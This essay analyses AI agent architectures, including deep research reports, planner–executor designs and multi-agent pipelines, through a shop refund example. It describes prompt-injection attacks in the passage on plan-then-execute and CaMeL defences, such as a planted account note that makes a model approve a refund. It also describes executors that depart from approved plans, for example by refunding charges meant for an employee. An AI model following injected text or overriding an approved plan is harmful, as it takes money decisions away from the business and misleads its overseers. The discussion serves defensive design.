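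*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that nobody can reliably audit afterward how a research agent selected its evidence, even with a log of its actions. It proposes linking each important claim to specific evidence and showing contradictions between sources. That would help the manager check the claims about the three national couriers. But to learn why the regional courier is missing from the report, she would need a record of what the agent rejected and its reasons. A log might show only that the agent visited the courier's website.

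### Reports that recommend

OpenAI advertised deep research from the start to shoppers who wanted "hyper-personalized recommendations" on cars, appliances and furniture. In another launch example, a user asks for statistics on phones and language learning in 20 countries, and for advice on where to launch an iPhone translation app. OpenAI's *Eine Einführung in Deep Research* (2025), the German version of the announcement, reproduces the whole report. The report ranks Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia first, puts Mexico and Brazil in a second tier, and lists China and Russia as less feasible.

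The user had asked for recommendations, so the agent did nothing wrong by making them, but it went beyond analysis, and the ranking depends on some questionable interpretation. The user wanted to know what percentage of people in each country want to learn another language. The report rates interest as high in the United States because 70% of people regret losing their ability in a foreign language, and in Spain because 88% learned one at school, but neither figure measures current interest. The report also suggests Saudi Arabia as a possible second-tier market because of its "historically high iPhone uptake", although the report's own table puts the iPhone's share there at about 24%, the same as in Mexico.

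A careful reader could catch both problems from the figures in the table, but someone who skipped to the recommendations would learn only that the top markets have many iPhones and strong demand for languages.

Recommendations remain a normal use of these products. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a guide updated in September 2026, suggests asking for vendor scorecards, fixes for usability problems and recommended approaches to software faults. Some of its sample prompts include instructions to separate evidence from hypotheses, and it tells users to review the sources before relying on a report. Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* describes the company's research feature as a way to "make decisions and take action faster".

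The manager could ask for only the evidence for and against each courier, with no ranking. This would lower the level of decision automation, but as with the refund agent, the wording of the findings could still leave her little to decide.

### Which research modes can act

Among deep research assistants, ChatGPT's most clearly stops before the action stage. It can read from connected apps such as Google Drive but does not use their write functions. Its web searches still carry the risks of any search, such as disclosing private facts.

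OpenAI has also combined research with action. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes a product that joined deep research with Operator, an agent that carried out tasks on websites through a remote browser. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and its *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks. Since August 2026, ChatGPT Work has been able to complete tasks on some websites that require a login, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

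In November, Mangalam (2026) reported in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience* that OpenAI planned to merge the Chat and Work tabs. The research mode would still be read-only, but the manager might read a report that favours one courier and act on it in her next message by asking ChatGPT to open an account.

Google's agent cannot use functions a developer has written for it, but it can connect to remote servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving AI applications access to tools and data. These servers may offer tools that create, change or delete data, as Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains. So whether the agent can change anything probably depends on which servers the developer connects.

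Anthropic leaves it to users to keep Claude from going beyond acquisition and analysis. During a research run, Claude can call tools from a user's connectors without further approval, so Anthropic advises users to disable any that can write to other applications. But Basic Memory, a company whose software connects Claude to a store of notes, tells its users that Claude cannot use any MCP connector during research. The two companies may be describing different versions of the feature. Following Anthropic's advice is safer, because a user who wrongly believed that Claude couldn't use her connectors would have no reason to disable anything.

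Microsoft gives its research assistant more ways to act. Researcher with Computer Use works on a temporary virtual computer, where it can click, type, run code and sign in to websites to reach material behind a paywall. It requires the user's confirmation before sensitive steps such as signing in or sending an email. This limits what it can do on its own, but an assistant that can send email does more than read and report.

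### How accurate are the reports?

Accurate representation of sources matters because the reader usually sees only the report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks that tested this. DRBench, from 2025, has 100 PhD-level research tasks, and one part of it checks whether each cited page supports the claim. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research to 94% for Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 50 citations would contain between 3 and 11 that did not support their claims.

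DRACO (2026) uses 100 tasks in ten fields, drawn from real requests to Perplexity, an AI search service. The best system's two lowest scores were 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. DRACO's tasks and grading differ from DRBench's, so these scores don't mean that citations got worse after DRBench. Newer models may do better on both measures.

The kinds of error matter as much as the rates. *ReportBench* (2025) describes several errors that its researchers found by hand. OpenAI's deep research made a claim about work by a researcher named Kulkarni, who had published on the topic, but the report's references didn't include the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that counts bus passengers from video and cited a link that didn't work.

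Errors of interpretation are harder for a reader to find than dead links, which can be spotted with a click. Another system had citation precision and recall of about 85%, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* attributes most of its remaining errors to inaccurate paraphrases and to connections that the sources did not support, rather than to invented sources. The manager would have to read the courier's figures to discover that the report had overstated them.

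Sometimes the component that writes the report hasn't read the sources either. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, the writer can use a plan, one-page notes from other agents, and the titles in a list of web addresses. A citation check starts from the claims in the report, so an agent could get a perfect score even if it had left out the regional courier.

### Information or a recommendation?

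The older experiments on pilots and military commanders suggest that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong diagnosis. Recent experiments with AI suggest that the choice between providing information and making recommendations is less simple.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with 35 clinicians, who watched 12 simulated cases of injured children. They had about two minutes per case to decide on several treatments, including a blood transfusion and brain surgery. In three cases they had no AI support. In three more, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings as they came in. In the other six, the display also gave a risk estimate and recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors, and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

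The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support, and 1.26 times as high with information alone. The increase with information alone could have been due to chance, but so could the difference between the two kinds of support, so the experiment does not show that recommendations are better than information. Decisions that clinicians settled before any recommendation appeared were also more accurate in the recommendation cases (64%, against 55% with information alone), although the displays were the same up to that point. The recommendations may therefore not explain the whole advantage.

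Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while the clinician was still working on the case, and the clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two of them. Most clinicians had already chosen an answer before the recommendation appeared. Someone reading a research report is in a weaker position because she often reads the recommendation before forming her own view.

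An experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, shows that analysis can make a recommendation more useful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support from a model that was right 60% of the time on its own.

| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
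|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The overall figures are weighted averages of the other two. People given the language model's explanation, for instance, had an accuracy of 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5%, or 72.5%. They were the only group that did better than the model alone. They were also the best at rejecting its mistakes, although they still missed more than half of them.

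This is encouraging for reports that explain their conclusions, but an LSAT question, unlike a report on couriers, gives the reader everything she needs to test the explanation. The benefit also varies from task to task. In a randomised experiment, *From Text to Trust* (Li, 2025) found that adding a language model's analysis to a recommendation did not significantly improve people's decisions. The analysis helped them rely on the recommendation more appropriately only when an algorithm chose which parts to show.

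Both of those experiments kept the recommendation. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared a language model that made suggestions with one that gave feedback on a person's own reasoning and extended it. The feedback generally led to more reflection and better outcomes, while the suggestions took less effort and gave people new ideas. This supports letting the manager write down her own view of the couriers first, though she would lose some of the convenience that makes people use these assistants.

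Citations may also help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when a language model listed its sources. However, the model did not explain how the sources supported its answers.

Even experts sometimes accept a language model's mistakes when it cites sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions about medical cases both alone and with a model that cited sources. Working alone, they were wrong in 215 of 736 responses. When the model was right in those cases, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. Their accuracy improved overall, but they also accepted some of the model's mistakes.

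People don't always follow AI advice, even when they like it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked people to make a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. The chatbots gave more facts and stated their opinions more often than the human advisers did, and people found them more trustworthy and convincing, but donations did not differ between the groups. A donation depends largely on what a person values, which an adviser may not easily change. If the manager has never compared couriers before, she has no such firm views to begin with.

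None of these experiments gave people the same deep research report with and without its recommendation. That would be the most direct test of whether removing the recommendation protects readers.

### Can readers judge sources they haven't seen?

The case for deep research assistants is that a person still chooses what to do, and nothing happens until she decides. In the double-charge example, the agent went from its diagnosis to a refund request in a single output. A report, by contrast, gives the manager time to open a source, ask a colleague or ignore the advice. She may also know things the assistant could not find, such as which courier's driver leaves parcels in the rain.

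The objection is that the manager can only choose among the options in the report, and she has to judge them by the agent's account of the evidence. Some students in the space capsule experiment accepted a false diagnosis even after opening every display they needed to disprove it. The manager has fewer chances than they did to notice an error, since most of the evidence is on pages she hasn't opened.

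Managers have long relied on human analysts' reports without redoing the research, so expecting them to read every source is too high a standard. But a manager often knows an analyst's strengths and weaknesses, and can ask why he left something out. She can ask the agent too, although its explanation may omit the reasons that influenced its choice.

How much control the reader keeps therefore depends on what she already knows. A manager who has used all four couriers would notice that one was missing and could disagree with the ranking. A new manager would have little basis for doing either and might accept the first courier on the list, in which case the assistant would largely have made the decision for her.

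The new manager could ask the agent for a case for and against each courier, along with a list of the couriers it rejected. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests that a case for and against a claim may reduce over-reliance, though not eliminate it. If the choice depends on one courier's low damage rate, she should open the source for that figure and check what the courier counts as damage.

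## Does separating planner from executor bring the stage boundaries back?

A deep research assistant leaves the action to its reader, but the shop also needs a system that can issue refunds. A planner–executor agent splits that job between one component that writes a plan and another that carries out its steps. The original model treats choosing an action and carrying it out as separate stages, so this split seems to restore a boundary that the agent loop removed. But Wickens's advice depends on the boundary between analysis and decision instead.

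### Planning before the first tool call

Separating planning from execution began as a prompting technique. Researchers already knew that adding "Let's think step by step" to a maths problem helped language models solve it. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 with that prompt still left out a necessary step in 12 of 100 problems, so they told it to devise a plan and then carry it out. On six maths tests, this raised average accuracy from 70.4% to 72.9%, and more detailed instructions raised it to 76.7%. The model wrote the plan and the solution in one response and used no tools, so only the order of the text separated planning from execution.

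Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, divided the work among separate components:

1. A planner reads the question and writes every step in advance. Each step has a tool call and a placeholder, such as #E1, for the result.
2. Workers make the tool calls and fill in the placeholders. A later call can use #E1 even though the planner did not know what it would contain.
3. A solver reads the question, the plan and all the results, and writes the answer.

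ReWOO's planner never receives a result, which also greatly reduces the number of input tokens. Suppose the question and standing instructions take up F tokens, each step adds r tokens, and the task needs k steps. A loop processes the fixed text and all earlier steps again at each step, for a total of kF + rk(k − 1)/2 tokens. In ReWOO, the planner and the solver each process the fixed text once, and the solver also processes all the steps, for a total of about 2F + rk. If F is 1,000 and r is 200, a five-step task takes 7,000 tokens in the loop and about 3,000 in ReWOO, while a 20-step task takes 58,000 in the loop and about 6,000 in ReWOO.

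On six public tests with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct and was slightly more accurate, averaging 60.9% against 58.3%. (Xu and colleagues report an absolute gain of 4.4%, but their individual test results give 2.6 percentage points.) When the researchers made every tool return "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReAct tended to try one failed tool after another until it ran out of space. ReWOO finished its plan and answered anyway, presumably from memory, which is less useful for tasks such as issuing a refund than for quiz questions.

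A plan can also be a graph. In an example from *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's. The planner writes two searches and a calculation that depends on both. Ordinary software runs the searches at the same time, puts their results into the calculation and then runs it. Compared with ReAct, the system was up to 3.7 times as fast and cost up to 6.7 times less.

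### Revising the plan

Planning everything in advance works badly when the planner has little information about the environment. Xu and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, where an agent has to put a vase in a safe. Without the vase's location, the planner has to write a plan that covers every drawer, shelf and cabinet in the room. Even in simple searches, their planner sometimes wrote plans that relied on finding a person's age on a Wikipedia page that didn't give it.

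Kim and colleagues suggest two remedies. If the planner can predict the possible results, it can write a branch for each, as a programmer writes "if" and "else". Otherwise, the software can send the results back to the planner, which writes a new plan.

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach to its limit. After each action the executor takes on a website, the planner reads the current page and the earlier plans and actions, then writes a new plan for the rest of the task. In one example, a user asks the agent to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project. At first, the planner can only tell the executor to identify and follow the top contributor. Once the list of contributors is open, the planner puts the person's name in the plan.

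They tested several versions on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. All the versions below use the same Llama model, with or without training for its role.

| Planner | Tasks completed, untrained executor | Tasks completed, trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained, fixed plan | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained, fixed plan | 29.6% | 43.6% |
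| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

An untrained planner made the trained executor considerably worse, so adding a separate planner does not help by itself. Replanning improved results a lot, although the planner also received extra training for it. Erdogan and colleagues explain that with a fixed plan, the executor had to do some of the complex reasoning itself, such as interpreting search results that the planner had not seen.

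Replanning after every action is slow, and newer designs do it less often. The agent in *PreFlect* (2026) replans when progress stalls or the plan becomes unworkable. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) trains a model to decide for itself when to replan. At each step t, the model either writes a new plan pₜ (dₜ = 1) or keeps the old one (dₜ = 0, so pₜ = pₜ₋₁), and then acts. Although the equations have separate terms for deciding whether to plan, planning and acting, one model does all three in a single output. A diagram that shows the planner and executor as separate boxes may therefore describe an ordinary loop.

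### The double charge with a plan

In the earlier example, an agent looked up a customer's charges, concluded that one was a duplicate and refunded it. A planner that had read only her complaint might write this instead:

1. Look up the customer's charges in the past week.
2. Look up the refund policy.
3. Ask a model whether the charges include a duplicate that qualifies for a refund under the policy.
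4. If they do, refund the duplicate. Otherwise, pass the complaint to an employee.
5. Tell the customer the outcome.

The classic order is to acquire information, analyse it, decide and act. Here the planner makes a conditional decision to give a refund, rather than store credit, before the executor acquires the account records. The executor then has a model analyse the records and acts as the planner specified.

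| Choice | With a fixed plan | With a new plan after each result |
|---|---|---|
| Which records to read | Planner, before any lookup | Planner, again after each lookup |
| When to stop looking | Planner, before any lookup | Planner, after each lookup |
| Whether the charge is a duplicate | The model in step 3 | That model or the planner |
| Refund, credit or employee | Planner, before any lookup | Planner, after seeing the charges |
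| What to do about an unforeseen problem | Nobody, unless a general branch covers it | Planner, when the problem appears |

The fixed plan lists every lookup, so a reader can see before anything runs that the agent will not open the employees' notes. In the single loop, the record did not show the agent's decision to stop searching.

How much is decided in the plan depends on the executor. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), an executor can be a simple program that calls the listed functions in order, a small model that matches each step to a tool, or a complete ReAct agent that pursues each step as a goal. If step 4 were "resolve the overcharge", a ReAct executor could search the account again, reinterpret the charges and choose store credit. The plan would then name a goal and leave most of the decision to the executor. Even the instruction to identify the top contributor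 and follow them combines analysis and action in one step.

Suppose one of the two charges is still pending. The refund policy requires both to have settled, so the model in step 3 answers no and the fixed plan sends the complaint to an employee, who may find that the pending charge will disappear by itself the next day. A replanning agent could look up how long pending charges last and then tell the customer to wait. It would handle the complaint better, but its planner would read the evidence, interpret it and choose a response in a single output, as the model did in the original loop. If the shop lets the agent use what it finds, a planner that reads everything can't also keep the choice of remedy separate from the evidence.

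### Comparisons with a single loop

Early results favoured planners partly because the loops of the time often got stuck. Newer comparisons are more mixed. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) tested ReAct and Plan-and-Act with three older models. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o did about equally well with both (80.6% and 81.3%), and a small Llama model scored 29.9% with each. On ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, planning reduced the Llama model's success rate from 18.5% to 11.8%.

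Planning in advance seems to work best when the task is predictable. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses data-querying tasks to compare choosing one tool call at a time with writing a whole plan and replanning only when a call fails. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes a comparison of this kind in which the two approaches were equally accurate and full planning used a third to half as many tokens.

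Separation can also save time. *KAIJU* (2026) ran both designs in one system with the same tools, and complex queries took 9.5 seconds with a planned graph of calls and 28.9 seconds with ReAct. This was partly because the planned version could use a cheaper model to evaluate the results, while ReAct used one model for every stage. So an engineer can at least choose a different model for some stages, but that choice does not determine how much each stage does without a person.

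Agents with similar accuracy may differ in how complete their evidence is. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) gave several agent designs the same model and the same budget of tool calls, and asked them to find the causes of faults in cloud systems. On one system, a design with a planner and a ReAct executor was about as accurate as OpenCode, a coding agent (0.62 vs. 0.63), but its evidence was less complete (0.50 vs. 0.71). A person checking its diagnosis would have less evidence to work with.

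The most informative comparison varies how strictly the software holds an agent to its plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with three recent models with downloadable weights. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were as follows.

| Test | Plain loop | Loop that has its own plan to read | Fixed plan, enforced | Enforced steps, plan revised after each |
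|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| Mind2Web (web navigation) | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% |

Enforced plans helped the agent considerably in the simulated house but made it worse on WebArena. Revising the plan helped this model a little on every test, but across all three models it beat the fixed plan in only seven of twelve comparisons. The paper's headline gain, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, comes from a method that carries out several plans and keeps the best attempt. Another method reached 96% when given three attempts, so much of that gain probably came from the extra attempts.

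### Do agents keep to their plans?

Giving a loop a plan to read made little difference in these results, partly because the agents often departed from it. Oota and colleagues checked whether each agent carried out the steps of its own plan in order, allowing extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed this check, depending on the model and the test. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B followed 36.5% of plans with four or five steps and 9.5% of plans with six or seven.

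The check is strict, because one skipped step fails the whole run, and it is not very reliable. On 100 runs, it agreed only weakly with two human judges, who agreed with each other about as weakly. Loosely worded steps may make it hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan. The decline with length is large enough that it probably reflects a real problem, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

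In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied plans that agents received in their instructions. They analysed 21,120 runs in which four older models tried to repair software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. Their compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions: the share of phases that appear, the share that first appear in the right order, and a fraction that falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that only found the code and then patched it would score (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^⅓, or about 0.63.

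How closely agents followed the plan varied by model and task. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. When the researchers moved the patch ahead of the test in the plan, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. Even agents with no plan followed parts of the standard one, presumably because of their training. So a run that matches its plan is not proof that the plan controlled it.

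Even so, all four models repaired fewer bugs without the standard plan, and a plan with a missing phase could be worse than no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps led to more repairs.

An agent that departs from its plan to skip a needless test is using good judgement. But departures matter when a designer has put a safeguard on the plan. If the shop approves a plan that sends doubtful charges to an employee, and the executor refunds one anyway, the shop's approval has not controlled the decision.

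### Plans that software enforces

Security researchers have a different reason to make plans binding. If an agent fixes its actions before it reads any untrusted text, instructions hidden in that text cannot add further actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this pattern plan-then-execute. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't make the agent email anyone else, but it can change the email's contents.

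CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea more thoroughly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or blocks the call.

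Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity: the program fixes every possible sequence of tool calls, and the results can only affect which of them runs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that an injection can still make the second model's answer wrong, and the program will use that answer. In the double-charge plan, a note on the customer's account could make the model in step 3 answer yes, and the program would issue a refund that it shouldn't. The note could not send the money to a stranger unless the plan took the recipient from untrusted text.

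Another problem for the shop is that the planner works from the customer's complaint, which could contain an injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that plan-then-execute does not protect against injections in the request itself. The shop could avoid this by having an employee write one program for billing complaints and using a model only to identify those complaints.

The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks that required several agents to cooperate, each running its own copy. The share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop might be larger or smaller for a single agent. Most failures occurred because the program was already final when a result showed that the task needed another action.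 In some runs, an agent requested data from one period but received data from another, and the program continued unchanged.

Earlier tests probably understated how much defences that depend on an initial plan reduce task completion. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the usual test for such defences, required an agent to change its plan. All 60 of its own tasks do, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. Agents using these defences, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of these tasks. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an online service that has changed its address. An agent has to read the new documentation and change its plan, but one with a fixed plan may repeat the failed call and never finish.

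Two designs from November 2026 try to allow replanning without giving the planner untrusted text. In *Kaer* (2026), the components that carry out a plan can report a failure only by choosing from a fixed list of conditions. The planner uses the condition to repair the plan, and the software accepts the repair only if it satisfies the policies or the user explicitly authorises it. In *Trident* (2026), the planner can also add unplanned actions based on information from untrusted content, without receiving the raw text.

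For the double charge, the list might include "charge still pending". The planner could then add a lookup or tell the customer to wait, but it would never read her claim that a manager had promised her $200, even if the claim were true.

### Labels, order and levels

A plan helps most with labelling, one of the three meanings of "separate". It names most of the steps before they happen, and its placeholders distinguish a lookup from the use of its result. The labels are reliable only if software enforces the plan, since an agent that is merely given the plan to read may not follow it. The labels are also only as specific as the steps, and a step such as "Resolve the overcharge" could cover all four stages.

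Separating planner from executor does not restore the classic order of the stages. An enforced plan has a definite order that a reader can know in advance, but it begins with a conditional decision and then moves to acquisition and analysis. Replanning brings back the cycle of the original loop. Parasuraman and colleagues never required a strict sequence, so the order matters less than whether a designer can set the level of automation for each stage separately.

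The kind of plan makes a large difference here. If the five-step refund plan ran as a program, the shop could replace the model in step 3 with a clerk. The program would have to act on her yes or no, whereas an agent in a loop might reread the account and overrule her. The shop could also follow Wickens's advice by letting the model report whether the two charges are for the same order and having the clerk choose the remedy. Either change would leave the other steps as they were, because the enforced plan is a conventional program, even if a language model wrote it, and its parts are as separate as the devices in the hospital.

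An agent that replans after every result offers no such choice. Its planner analyses and decides in one output, so the shop can intervene between planner and executor only before the action, where a loop already allows it to block a tool call. A fixed list of findings, as in *Kaer*, could separate analysis from decision, since the shop can have a clerk choose the finding and leave the response to the planner. But someone has to write that list before the complaints arrive, and a complaint that fits none of the findings will still need a person or a model that can read the whole account.

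## Do specialised agents with separate roles keep the stages apart?

A planner–executor agent divides a job between two components, while a role-specialised pipeline gives each of several agents a fixed role, such as researcher, planner, coder or reviewer. These roles can resemble the four stages. In the shop, one agent could look up the customer's charges, a second work out what happened, a third choose a remedy and a fourth issue the refund. But different job titles alone do not separate the agents in any way that helps the shop. The agents may have different tools, read different information or exchange messages in a fixed format, or they may differ only in a sentence of their instructions.

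### Brain, hands and eyes

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Actions*, analyse a scheme with a reporter, a planner and an actor, which they compare to an agent's eyes, brain and hands. The reporter describes camera images and other sensor data in words. The planner is a language model that reads the description and sets a subgoal. The actor, such as a robot arm, tries to achieve the subgoal through a series of movements. To move a teapot from a stove to a shelf, the planner might set four subgoals: grasp the teapot, lift it, move it to the shelf and release it.

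At step h, the world is in a physical state sₕ, and the reporter produces a description oₕ. In simplified form, the planner picks its next subgoal gₕ with probability π(gₕ | o₁, g₁, …, oₕ, ω), where ω is the task. The state sₕ does not appear in this expression, so the planner depends entirely on the reporter. If the description leaves out that the teapot is full of hot water, the planner has no other way to get that information. He and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the system falls short of the best possible choices over many tasks. Part of that limit comes from errors that remain after the planner and the reporter are trained.

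The boundaries in this scheme are nearly as firm as those between the hospital's devices, because the components have different inputs and outputs and engineers train them separately. A person could replace the reporter by typing descriptions, or replace the actor by steering the arm, and the planner could work as before. But the planner both interprets the description and chooses the subgoal, so the scheme has no boundary between analysis and decision, where Wickens would want one.

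### Managers and operators in a factory

*Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of agents built for a small production system at the University of Stuttgart. A manager agent turns a user's request into a plan and assigns the subtasks. Each operator agent controls one module, such as a storage station with conveyors and a robot arm. A summarisation agent only reports to the user.

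An operator's prompt lists its module's functions, and a filter sends the operator only relevant events. The operator outputs a reason and a command in a fixed format. For instance, when a sensor detects a carrier at the start of a conveyor, the operator notes the arrival and produces a command to run the conveyor forward for 13 seconds.

This system divides the work by machine, not by stage. Each operator interprets events, chooses a response and requests the action in one output, like the single agent in the double-charge example. The fixed format still makes an operator easy to replace. To create test cases, a person ran the machines through the command interface while the software recorded events.

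Xia and colleagues then gave several models 100 of these situations. GPT-4o produced the right command in 81 of them, including all the routine situations, which written procedures covered, but only 41% of the unexpected ones. People rated how plausible its reasons were, and the ratings for unexpected events averaged 4.0 out of 5. Even if the reasons for every correct command were rated 5, the reasons for the wrong commands would still have averaged about 3.3. A supervisor who checked only the reasons might therefore let many wrong commands through.

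Further training raised GPT-4o's score to 100%, but it was tested on the same cases it had trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new events. Xia and colleagues consider anything below 100% too unreliable for direct control and suggest having a person approve each proposed command. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) still lists the need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as a limitation.

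### A lead agent and its subagents

In the system behind Claude's research reports, a lead agent plans the research and creates subagents to search for different parts of the answer in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains that each subagent has its own context window and can have its own tools and instructions. Each subagent searches, judges the results, refines its next query and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to create more subagents. At the end, a citation agent matches the report's claims to sources.

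The agents are separated mainly by their contexts. The lead agent works from condensed findings, so if a subagent rejects the small regional courier, that courier may never appear in the lead agent's context. This separation does not match the stages, because each subagent acquires information, analyses it and chooses what to look for next within its own part of the question. The citation agent comes closest to doing only one kind of work.

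*Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of the coding agent Claude Code that lets a lead agent delegate to other agents with specialised roles, which research, debug and build in parallel.

### Roles in the prompt and roles in the software

An agent's role may exist only in its prompt. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The prompt told one agent, the lead, to divide up the work, and told the other 999, the helpers, to expect work from it. Every agent had the same tools, so nothing in the software stopped a helper from doing the lead's job.

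The firm boundaries came from controls outside the prompts. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a grader checked the proofs that agents submitted to the shared project. So roles that exist only in a prompt can organise work very well, at least when a program can check the result, but they don't limit what any agent can do.

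For the shop, the possible differences between agents would work as follows.

| What differs | Example | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent that reads accounts has no refund tool | It cannot issue a refund, whatever it reads | Its report can argue for one |
| Context | The agent that chooses the remedy gets the findings but not the account | It cannot reinterpret the charges | It cannot notice an error in the findings |
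| Message format | The findings are three yes-or-no answers | The first agent cannot add a recommendation | Facts that fit none of the questions get lost |
| Prompt only | Two identical agents, one of them told to review the other's refunds | Nothing for certain | Both may make the same mistake |

Software teams often use the arrangement in the last row, with a "coder" and a "reviewer" that share a model, a context and a set of tools. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of research by Anthropic, reports that agents built on the same model vary little and often make the same key decisions. The reviewer may therefore catch some slips but misread the code in the same way as the coder. The reviewer would be a better check if it ran tests that the coder could not edit, and if the software rejected code that failed them.

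Fixed formats can cause failures because a model may not follow them. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system called AgentVerse, in which a model first has to list a set number of agents in a required format. With a small model from 2024, format errors caused more than half of the failures on two of three tests. *MASLab* picked this case because it was an outlier, and newer models probably do better, but a pipeline with many handovers has many points where such errors can occur.

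### What goes wrong at the handovers

Cemri and colleagues published the best-known classification of these failures in 2025. It covers 1,642 records of agent teams from seven software frameworks and sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *ToMAS* (2026) concludes from it that most failures come from unclear specifications and poor coordination, not from weak models. However, a language model labelled the records, and it is often a matter of judgement whether a bad handover or a weak model caused a failure.

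Anthropic ran into specification problems with its research system. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

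Other errors pass from one agent to the next because no agent checks them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In a pipeline divided by stage, the decision agent would be treating an empty analysis as a finding. A single agent can make the same mistake, but it at least has the search results in its context.

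Agents may also fail to combine what they know. 冷眸 reports that in Anthropic's experiments, groups whose members each held part of the relevant information chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. Splitting up context to create a boundary between agents stops one from overruling another, but it also stops that agent from correcting the other's mistakes.

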